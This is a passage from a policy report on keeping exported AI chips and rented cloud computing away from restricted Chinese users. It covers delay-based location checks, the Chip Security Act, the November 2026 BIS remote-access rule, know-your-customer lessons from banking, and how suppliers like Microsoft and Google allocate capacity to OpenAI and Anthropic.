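| Shanghai | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | About 7,270 km |

At fibre speed, the Tokyo chip passes because no part of China is within 933 km of Osaka, and the Shanghai chip fails. At light speed, the Tokyo chip also fails because part of north-eastern China is within 1,400 km of Osaka. The light-speed limit is safer, because a smuggler could evade the fibre-speed limit with a radio or laser link, but it produces more false alarms. After some trials with real network times, IAPS thought the light-speed limit might fail legitimately located chips in more than half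 of cases.

Suppose BIS tests 100,000 exported chips, of which 1,000 have been smuggled into China. If all the smuggled chips and half of the others fail, BIS gets 50,500 alarms, only about 2% of them from smuggled chips. Chips in the same building would often fail together, so BIS would have fewer sites than alarms to investigate, but probably still far too many.

More landmarks would help. A server in Tokyo could easily confirm that the Tokyo chip was nearby, and IAPS expects that several dozen landmarks would cover the world. An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests taking about 20 measurements per check and using the fastest. Officials would act only if suspicious results continued for hours or days.

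Landmarks can also time messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance in their region. The outline cites research with a median error under 100 km. But these tighter estimates depend on how traffic normally behaves, not on physical limits, and the outline's method accepts that about 5% of the calibration measurements will come from farther away than the estimate allows. A smuggler could exploit this by leasing dark fibre (spare private cable that avoids the internet's detours), so that a distant chip replies as fast as a nearby one normally would. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk, about 100 km away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Someone with thousands of smuggled chips could afford that.

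Some smuggled chips would pass even a perfect timing test. If someone extracts a chip's key, a computer in Malaysia can reply for a chip in China. A chip in a permitted data centre also passes when a barred company rents it over the internet. The test doesn't cover shipping and storage, because a chip in a crate can't reply. To cover that stage, US authorities have hidden trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025).

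A chip's failure to respond to a timing test is a useful lead only if someone expects a response. This is the strongest reason to combine timing tests with a registry, which officials could use to identify the chips that are not responding and find out whom to ask about them.

### Nvidia's software and the evidence so far

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already gives data-centre operators some of this information. Nvidia offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants, who install a program on their servers. The program reports each GPU's condition to an Nvidia cloud service but can't change the GPU's settings. The Fleet Intelligence dashboard also shows where the GPUs are, according to TechSpot.

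Nvidia's software can check a GPU's digital signature every day or on demand, and a dummy server would fail the check. But the check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The larger weakness is that Nvidia makes the service optional, so a smuggler can leave it off even if honest operators install it to find faulty hardware.

Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location checks based on communication delays to its own servers. The checks will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald also mention a successful but rudimentary prototype on H100s. The accuracy research in the unsigned outline used networks in Europe and the United States, where conditions may differ from those in Southeast Asia. Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for location checks on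 AI chips in the countries where smuggling is most likely, though BIS would need one to know how many investigators to hire.

A chip industry trade group and one of the bill's sponsors disagree about whether wider use is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking Congress was considering "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, the sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

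Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price of Megaspeed's GB300 imports, $12.5 million would buy about 280 chips. CSET thinks the most practical approach is timing tests, with inspections to follow up leads, but that the tests' shortcomings have had too little attention. It favors letting companies try different methods before BIS makes any of them compulsory.

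### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The Senate text on the U.S. Congress website gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on chips before export. A July draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended this to a year. It also changed "outfitted with" security mechanisms to "secured by" them, which can more easily include measures outside the chip.

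The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

- Within a year, exported chips must have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. Periodic on-site audits count, as do software and hardware checks.
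- Also within a year, Commerce must issue a rule on reporting to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.
- Commerce has two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and may require them up to two years after that.
- Commerce may keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but doesn't have to.

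Commerce could therefore comply without making any chip report its location. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits would give owners time to move evidence. Periodic audits could still be unannounced, but the quoted text doesn't require that. Making the registry optional is a more serious gap, because without a registry BIS may not know which chips to audit or which have stopped replying.

The reporting duty would also make false alarms a bigger problem. If a timing test often fails chips that haven't been smuggled, companies will either send BIS thousands of useless reports or choose a looser test that smugglers can pass.

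The act is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence authorisation bill. Senator Tim Scott backed such measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). They were still not law on 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks had called on the Senate to pass the export-control legislation in the defence bill.

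### Locating a chip or switching it off

A location check is a sensor that informs a controller, such as Nvidia or BIS, which must still decide what to do. Some researchers propose also building an actuator into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that determines its own location and restricts its operation in prohibited areas. IAPS suggests a milder version that slows the connections between chips, which would hamper large training runs but leave each chip usable for smaller jobs.

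An automatic shut-off needs far more reliable location checks than an investigator does. After a false alarm, an investigator may waste a visit, but a shut-off would stop an honest customer's work. A broken landmark or damaged cable could stop many customers' work at once. The unsigned outline therefore proposes adding automatic shut-offs only after thorough testing of the location checks.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia opposes all built-in shut-offs and calls them a "gift to hackers". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. The security objection is strong, because anyone who stole the credentials for a shut-off could disable many data centres. Nvidia also mentions GPUs in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, but a rule could exempt those and cover only the chips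 that need export licences.

Nvidia also worries that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. In 2025, China's cyber regulator alleged that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). It demanded documents about the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that any such backdoor existed. It faced this accusation even though no law required such features, and a legal requirement would make future denials much harder to believe. Because the regulator objected to tracking as well as remote shutdown, a feature that only reports location might not reassure it.

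Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that it doesn't require the kill switch or geofencing (limits on where a chip will work) that Nvidia fears. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill that way, which addresses most of Nvidia's case against this particular bill. IAPS adds that a timing test reveals only a rough location, and that reliable checks could reduce the need for export restrictions on whole countries. A Malaysian data centre that now needs a licence might accept the test in return for faster approval.

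The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects to compulsory location checks, even ones that can't shut the chip off, because the new feature could be a security weakness. Any software that accepts outside messages carries some risk, though a flaw in a program that can only sign a reply should do less damage than a flaw in one that can disable the chip. Nvidia accepts a comparable risk with its Fleet Intelligence software. It says this software differs from built-in controls because customers choose to install it, but a check that depends on the customer's consent will miss customers who are smuggling chips.

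*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a tamper-resistant processor that could enforce rules on a chip anywhere in the world. If it worked, regulators would hardly need to know where the chip was. But it would probably require new chips, and foreign buyers would have to trust whoever set the rules.

Even if a chip has no built-in shut-off, a location alarm can lead BIS to inspect a site or Nvidia to withhold support and future sales. These actions can't stop a chip already running in China, whereas a cloud provider can suspend a customer's account.

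## Customer checks and remote access at cloud providers

A company that can't lawfully buy an AI chip may still be able to rent time on one over the internet, and checking the chip's location won't reveal this. The cloud provider is best placed to notice who is really using the chip, but until November 2026 US export rules mostly did not require the provider to ask.

### From sign-up to suspension

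Suppose a new company in Singapore asks a cloud provider for 1,000 H100s for 30 days. A provider acting as a controller would go through five steps:

1. Identify the customer. The provider records a name, an address and a means of payment. A stricter check traces the ownership upward to the people or parent company at the top.
2. Meter the use. The provider counts chips and hours anyway, because it bills for them.
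3. Notice unusual scale. A customer that rented eight chips last month and wants 1,000 now deserves another look.
4. Report. The provider tells a regulator what it has found, if the law allows it and a regulator is willing to listen.
5. Restrict. The provider refuses the order, caps the number of chips or suspends the account.

Metering gives a firm upper limit on how much computing the customer can do:

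maximum operations = number of chips × peak speed × time

An H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds. The Singapore company can therefore perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Real training runs often reach around 40% of peak speed, which would give about 10^24 operations. The provider can work this out from the invoice without looking at the customer's files.

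| What the provider sees | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, registration and payment details | Who the customer is | The payer is a reseller or a front company |
| Number of chips and hours | The most computing the customer can have done | The chips sat idle for part of the time |
| Heavy, regular traffic between the rented machines | One large job, such as training a model | A weather or physics simulation |
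| Many small exchanges with the outside world | A finished model answering its users | An ordinary website or a game |

Cloud providers normally don't see a customer's code, training data or the purpose of the work. Customers insist on this because few companies would put trade secrets on a machine whose owner could read them. Some recent chips, including the H100, can also encrypt a customer's work while it is running. A provider sees more when it manages the customer's software, and less when it leases out a whole building of machines.

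A provider applying export controls mainly needs to know who the customer is, so not knowing what code the customer runs does little harm. That gap matters more when the provider is trying to spot dangerous training, because it then needs to know what the customer is making, which isn't shown on the invoice.

Resellers weaken both kinds of check. If the Singapore company sublets its 1,000 chips to 50 other firms, the provider has a record of only one customer, whose business looks ordinary, and the provider's process model is wrong about all 50 users.

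### Clouds as intermediaries for government

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that the law require cloud providers to check their customers. Egan and Heim borrowed the idea from banking, where banks must establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones. Their scheme would cover only customers whose use of computing power exceeded a threshold. Providers would keep records on those customers and report high-risk ones to the US government, which would need staff who understood the reports. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to change over time so that it would cover frontier development without burdening everyone else, and they wanted other countries to adopt similar rules.

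They argued that controlling rented computing is more precise than controlling chip sales. A government that blocks a sale makes one decision about everything the chip might be used for. A cloud provider can allow a small job, refuse a large one, and change either decision later.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues extended the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives providers four roles:

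- As securers, they protect AI systems and data centres from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they hold information about customers and their use of computing power that policymakers may need.
- As verifiers, they check whether customers' activities match what the customers have declared or what the rules permit.
- As enforcers, they act against customers who break the rules.

In a control structure, record keeping and verification provide feedback, and enforcement is the actuator. Security restrains customers but also protects them. Developers want providers to guard their models against theft, so the security role should meet the least resistance.

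Verification is technically the hardest task. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can infer, from information they mostly already hold, how much computing a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or running a finished model. That would let a provider check a developer's claim that it stayed below a legal threshold for training compute.

Both proposals rely on the government to supply the goal, but US export law had gone the other way for more than a decade.

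### How rented chips stayed outside the rules

In October 2008 an unnamed company asked BIS how the export rules applied to cloud computing, then a new business. The company said providers could not see the programs their customers ran. In its reply, BIS (2009) reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user. The service itself was therefore not subject to the export regulations, and the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

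Under the opinion, a provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Sending controlled software to the customer also still counted as an export.

The company had also asked about a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using certain exported computers, even remotely. In a cloud, a job moves among many machines, and nobody could tell which user was on which machine. BIS concluded that the bar did not apply where such tracing was impossible. It gave up the constraint because it lacked the feedback to enforce it, although it could have asked providers to build systems that supplied that feedback.

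A safety engineer would say that BIS, in this opinion, drew the system boundary around the movement of goods. The chip, its exporter and its destination were inside the boundary, and the person logged in to the chip was outside it, like the weather in Leveson's nuclear plant example. Providers had no duty to ask who their users were, so BIS had no reason to expect reports about them. Its process model therefore included chips in permitted countries but not the people using them.

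Later opinions took the same position, including one in 2011 on providers' foreign technical staff. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the opinions placed the burden of compliance on the cloud's user instead of the provider. In 2014 a company asked BIS (2014) whether the same reasoning covered software that customers use online without downloading it, and BIS agreed that no export took place. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the 2014 opinion let the online software industry grow quickly because companies did not have to treat each customer as a possible export.

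The boundary was reasonable in 2009, when people rented computers mainly to store files and run modest programs, and anyone who needed a supercomputer generally had to buy one. It became a problem in October 2022, when the United States began to restrict the chips themselves. A Chinese company then could not import an A100, the leading Nvidia chip of the time, but the rules generally let it rent one in another country.

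### Restricted users who rented

Several Chinese organisations have rented remote access to restricted US chips. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, had been renting access to A100s. In August 2024 Reuters found from public tender documents that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. One of them, Shenzhen University, paid about $28,000 for an Amazon cloud account that gave it access to A100s and H100s. It bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, so Amazon's direct customer was the intermediary.

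Later deals were much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought the servers from Aivres, which was also one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Alibaba's commitment to Megaspeed may have been a larger rental of the same kind.

Another Journal report, from June 2025, shows how a customer can get around a provider's checks. Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models on about 300 rented servers. Because they carried the data by hand, a provider watching for large transfers from China would have seen little. Their company also rented the servers through a locally registered firm with Malaysian directors.

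None of this was necessarily illegal. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that, before November 2026, US controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to users in countries where they could not have sent the chips. BIS now seems to take a stricter view of some earlier arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of those arrangements contestable.

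The cases don't show how common the practice was. Reporters found them in public tenders and through people willing to talk, and the companies with the most to hide would not turn up either way. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no estimate of the total when it announced the new rule. But renting was clearly easier than smuggling, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls it "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

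### Three attempts to bring users inside

The Commerce Department made the first broad attempt to require customer checks in January 2024. Its proposed rule would have required US cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned them. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal covered the first four steps of the control loop, and it would also have let Commerce restrict particular foreign customers.

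The draft US rule on customer checks and AI training reports rested on two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021, about foreign hackers who used American servers. President Biden signed the second, about AI, in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reporting duty on AI training. Carnegie Endowment (2025) still described the customer checks as a draft that month, and they do not appear to have become a final rule.

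The Remote Access Security Act takes a different approach and would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House passed a version in September 2024 that stalled in the Senate, then passed another on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins report that four senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill in December 2025 and that the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate appears not to have voted on either bill by early December 2026.

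The bill would add remote access by foreign persons to the activities that BIS can license, where the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would still have to decide which chips, users and purposes needed a licence. A Senate version gives examples, including the training of models that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. The customer's use is a more relevant test of danger than their nationality, but a provider that can't see code or data would struggle to apply it. Reinsch and Putnam had already warned, in *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, that one narrow option for controlling cloud services would depend on providers' judgement and on customers' honesty about their intentions. They preferred to control particular users, as existing export rules do.

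The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers need a law to do this because the Stored Communications Act limits what US providers may tell the government about their customers. The most careful providers will use a voluntary channel, but the careless ones, who probably have the worst customers, will not.

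One customer-check duty did come into force in January 2026, when BIS reopened some sales of advanced chips to China. As a condition of the licences, BIS requires the company that receives the chips to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS therefore depends on a buyer in China to screen users, and it has little means of finding out whether the buyer does.

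### The rule of November 2026

Section 744.24 of the export regulations, part of a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, made remote users matter to most exporters of advanced chips. According to Wiley Rein, the section leaves the 2009 opinion standing in a narrower form, because it still does not treat renting remote access to the chips as an export. It requires a licence for the chips themselves, depending on what someone plans to do with them.

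A seller of chips, or a data-centre operator, has to answer four questions:

1. Is it exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced AI chips or the servers that contain them?
2. Will the chips go into a data centre that provides computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China?
3. Will that computing power exceed 12,000,000 TPP in total?
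4. Does the seller or operator "know" this?

If all four answers are yes, it needs a licence, and BIS will consider the application case by case. The location of the data centre and the nationality of its owner make no difference. A small share of American content also makes no difference, although it often exempts foreign-made products from US export rules.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in export law, so refusing to ask is no defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership or control. This is the main change since 2009, when a provider could decline to ask where a customer came from.

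Under this standard, even a provider that checked carefully might not "know" anything if the customer had a Singapore registration, a plausible business and forged ownership papers. The rule would then fail even though the customer was the only one in the control structure who had broken it.

The rule also covers a change of use. If a Thai data centre imports chips for local hospitals and later rents most of them to a Chinese AI company, the operator needs a licence at that point, even if the original sale was proper. The check is therefore continuous, which suits a cloud provider much better than Nvidia, because the provider receives new billing data every month and Nvidia may not hear about the change.

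Data centres that already served such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that want Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so for those that already have all the chips they need.

### The threshold in chips

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. At 16 bits, the threshold corresponds to:

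12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Faster chips reach it sooner.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 330 |

A cluster of 760 H100s would draw about a megawatt before cooling and, at Megaspeed's average price per chip, cost about $26 million. It would have less than a two-thousandth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster would need more than ten years to perform that many.

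A company that stayed just under the limit could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 without triggering section 744.24, though it would be far behind the leaders of late 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training of V3, its leading model of December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At the same efficiency, 760 H800s would need about five months.

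The limit separates the rental cases fairly well. At $2 per chip-hour, a low price for 2024, Shenzhen University's $28,000 would have bought about 18 hours on 760 H100s. A customer spending that sum over several months would stay far below the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would exceed it seven or eight times over, so Indosat's supplier would now need a licence if it knew of the arrangement, though it would need one anyway because the same rule covers chip shipments to Indonesia.

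The main difficulty for a large cloud provider is working out which use to count towards the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. A hyperscaler with linked sites in Tokyo, Frankfurt and Sydney might have to add together the use by Chinese customers at all three. It also needs to know whether to count those customers together or separately, because BIS refers to both "companies" and "an entity" in its introduction to the rule. If small customers count together, 40 Chinese start-ups with 20 H100s each would put a provider over the limit, although none could train a large model.

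The lawyers suggest that operators consider separating the computing they provide to such customers from the rest. That would make metering easier, but it could help a provider stay nominally under the limit by cutting the links between sites. Customers can also spread their work across unrelated providers, which the site-based threshold does little to prevent.

### Purposes and places the rule leaves out

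The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also means Chinese internet companies with large foreign audiences do not have to move their recommender work elsewhere.

It depends, however, on the purpose of the work, which a provider normally can't see. A cluster that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night. The provider could ask the customer to declare the purpose in writing, restrict the software it will run, or look for traffic that doesn't fit a recommender system. A declaration is easy to obtain but only as reliable as the customer, while the other two require providers to examine customers' work more closely than most now do.

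A second gap concerns chips inside the United States. The licence requirement covers only exports and transfers abroad, although BIS refers to data centres "wherever located". A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia stays in the country, so section 744.24 appears not to apply when a Chinese company rents it remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over such rentals. The gap is less dangerous than it sounds because US investigators can more easily visit an American data centre and courts can more easily compel it to act, but neither advantage helps if no one has asked who the customer is.

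*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calling the rule "an important step". The title overstates the rule's reach. The rule covers foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a substantial scale, which is probably most of the problem that had become public, but it doesn't cover small or domestic rentals.

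### Privacy, cost and lost customers

Customer checks give a provider, and perhaps a government, information that honest customers would rather keep private. Heim and colleagues answer that billing records and chip counts are enough for many purposes and that clouds already hold them. This is a good answer to concerns about code and data, but usage records can be sensitive too. For example, Google could infer from a jump in Anthropic's chip-hours that its rival had a new model on the way. A provider that monitors for safety needs to keep those records from its own product teams, and a regulator that collects them needs to keep them confidential.

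The relative cost of customer checks depends almost entirely on the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 760 H100s pays about $1.1 million a month. If a thorough ownership check costs $5,000, it adds less than half a percent to the first month's bill. For a student who rents one chip for an afternoon, the same check would cost far more than the rental. Continuous monitoring costs more. Latham & Watkins suggest that providers consider screening by location and internet address, stronger login controls and audit logs. A large cloud provider will already have many of these measures, but a new data-centre company in Malaysia may have to build them.

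Providers will also lose some customers. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that legislation on remote access would probably limit American innovation as well as restrict adversaries. Foreign companies with no connection to China may prefer a provider that runs fewer checks. The November rule limits this effect because it applies to the chips regardless of which provider runs them, so a customer who leaves Microsoft for a Malaysian cloud with the same Nvidia hardware faces the same restriction. Customers can still switch to clouds that use Chinese chips, but these are scarce, and the customers with the most reason to switch are those the rule targets.

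### What banks have learned about knowing customers

Shell companies are the hardest problem, and banks' decades of experience with them are not encouraging. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to establish who the client is. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. A restricted AI developer could therefore probably obtain a company with no visible link to China, and a cloud provider would have to identify the real owner from documents the customer supplied.

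Banks also send governments more reports than anyone can use. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. That figure may understate how useful the reports are, because banks have an interest in showing that their paperwork is wasted and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Even so, over-reporting is predictable, because banks face penalties for failing to report and almost none for reporting too much.

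Customer checks at banks seem to have a small overall effect on crime. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the money criminals laundered. That figure doesn't include the crimes that checks deterred or the cases that bank records helped to solve, and nobody has a good measure of either.

Cloud providers have some advantages over banks. A large training run occupies the same machines for weeks, which gives the provider time to investigate, whereas a criminal can move money through five accounts in a day. There are also far fewer large customers to check. If the world's AI computing power, about 20 million H100-equivalents, were divided into clusters at the rule's threshold, there would be about 26,000 clusters. The true number of customers that large must be much lower, because a few companies hold so much of the total. An agency could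 plausibly read a report on each one if the threshold stays high enough to exclude smaller customers.

These advantages help cloud providers notice and restrict a customer but do little to identify its owner. To do that, providers would need early warnings from BIS and the names of buyers that other companies had refused, which Megaspeed's suppliers lacked. Asking how a new company will pay for $1.1 million of computing a month would also help, though a rich parent company could send it the money.

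Banking also shows that a provider able to monitor its customers may fail to do so to save money. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored over six years while holding down its compliance budget. The bank had customer records, monitoring software and a legal duty to use them. A cloud provider with all three could fail in the same way, especially if one restricted customer accounted for a large share of its revenue.

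## How suppliers allocate computing capacity and can withdraw it

When chips are scarce, cloud providers decide which customers get them first, and chip designers make the same decision one step earlier in the supply chain. Companies usually make these choices to increase revenue, and no safety rule governs most of them. These decisions are still control actions in Leveson's sense, because they are deliberate and largely determine who can train a frontier model this year.

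### Contracts, deposits and investments

Large customers often reserve capacity years ahead on "take-or-pay" terms, under which they pay whether or not they use it. According to CoreWeave's 2025 share prospectus, its contracts typically ran for two to five years, and customers paid 15% to 25% of the total in advance. On a $10 billion contract, the advance payment would be at least $1.5 billion. The deposit helps the cloud provider borrow money and build capacity, but it also favours customers with rich backers, long before anyone knows what they will train.

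The largest contracts have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, often from companies that also own shares in them. The parties frequently revise these deals, so each entry gives the date of the announcement or first report.

| Supplier | Developer | Capacity the developer agreed to buy | Supplier's investment in the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $250 billion of cloud services (October 2025) | About 27% of the company (October 2025) |
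| Oracle | OpenAI | About $300 billion over roughly five years (September 2025) | None announced |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $38 billion over seven years (November 2025), plus $100 billion over eight (February 2026) | Up to $50 billion (February 2026) |
| Amazon | Anthropic | More than $100 billion over ten years (April 2026) | $8 billion by 2024, then up to $25 billion more (April 2026) |
| Google | Anthropic | Up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars (October 2025) | About 14% in early 2025, then up to $40 billion more (April 2026) |
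| Microsoft, using Nvidia chips | Anthropic | $30 billion of cloud services (November 2025) | Up to $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from Nvidia |

OpenAI's commitments in the table come to $688 billion, about 50 times its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. The company can pay only if it grows very fast or keeps raising money, so a supplier may one day cut it off simply for missing a payment.

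Nvidia agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, which spends much of its money on clouds that buy Nvidia chips. Nvidia has said its investments don't affect supply to other customers, but outsiders can't check this because the company doesn't publish how it ranks orders. Price is evidently not the only factor. Oracle's Larry Ellison told analysts in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Jensen Huang to dinner and begged him for more chips.

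Cloud providers also use their own chips, which leaves fewer for their customers. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that new chips went first to the company's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and to its research teams, and that cloud customers got the rest. She said that Azure, its cloud business, would have grown by more than 40% instead of 39% if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

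### Power to restrain without a duty to do so

Suppliers can refuse capacity and measure its use, but of the four conditions for a controller, they again meet the goal condition least well. Public announcements of the deals give amounts, dates and gigawatts, but none appears to make continued supply depend on how safely the developer behaves.

An investment makes the conflict worse. If Microsoft suspended OpenAI, it would lose cloud revenue and reduce the value of its stake in the company. Oracle has no announced stake but has a similar problem, since its OpenAI contract was equivalent to about two-thirds of the $455 billion in contracted future revenue it reported in September 2025. A supplier that depends so much on one customer will find it hard to threaten that customer.

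Google is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor. As a supplier it wants Anthropic to use more TPUs, as an investor it wants Anthropic to succeed, and as the owner of Google DeepMind it would gain if Anthropic's next model were delayed. These interests may partly cancel out. But if Google suspended Anthropic's access and cited safety, outsiders would have trouble deciding whether to believe it. Anthropic would have the same trouble with Google's explanation if Google merely delivered chips late.

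One possible remedy is to have someone else make the decision. For instance, a supplier could be allowed to act only after an outside evaluator or a regulator establishes that a safety condition has been met. The supplier would then be closer to an actuator, which is a suitable role for a company with a stake in the outcome.

### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

A government can also change what a supplier's allocation is for. The United States did so on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had presumed that it would deny a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Under the new rule it considers each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips individually, if the exporter certifies several things:

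- Sales to China won't delay any US customer's order for an advanced chip used in the United States.
- Making the chips won't take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what US customers have received for use at home, measured in TPP.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
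- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves.

Nvidia may send China up to half as many H200s as US customers have received since the product's launch, so a million US deliveries would allow 500,000 to China. The allowance grows as US customers buy more H200s and stops growing once they have moved on to newer chips.

The foundry condition is much harder to check. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 and newer Blackwell chips on the same 5/4-nanometre process family, which is fully booked. BIS can't tell whether an H200 for China displaced a Blackwell for a US customer without knowing what TSMC would otherwise have made. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), advises exporters to keep production forecasts and records of factory use as evidence. Those would help, although the exporters write the forecasts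 themselves.

The laboratory test confirms that a chip is no faster than the licence allows, but it doesn't check who will use it. Under a less noticed condition, a buyer that rents out computing may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user it hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba, which publishes many of its models, from freely releasing one trained on licensed H200s.

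The government, too, earns money from these sales, which BIS restrains. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must pass through the United States for testing, and those bound for re-export face a 25% tariff there. American startups and data centres are exempt, as Morgan Lewis explains. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster.

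Far fewer chips have reached Chinese data centres than companies asked to send.

| Stage | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | 3.4 million | Licence data, December 2025 to May 2026 |
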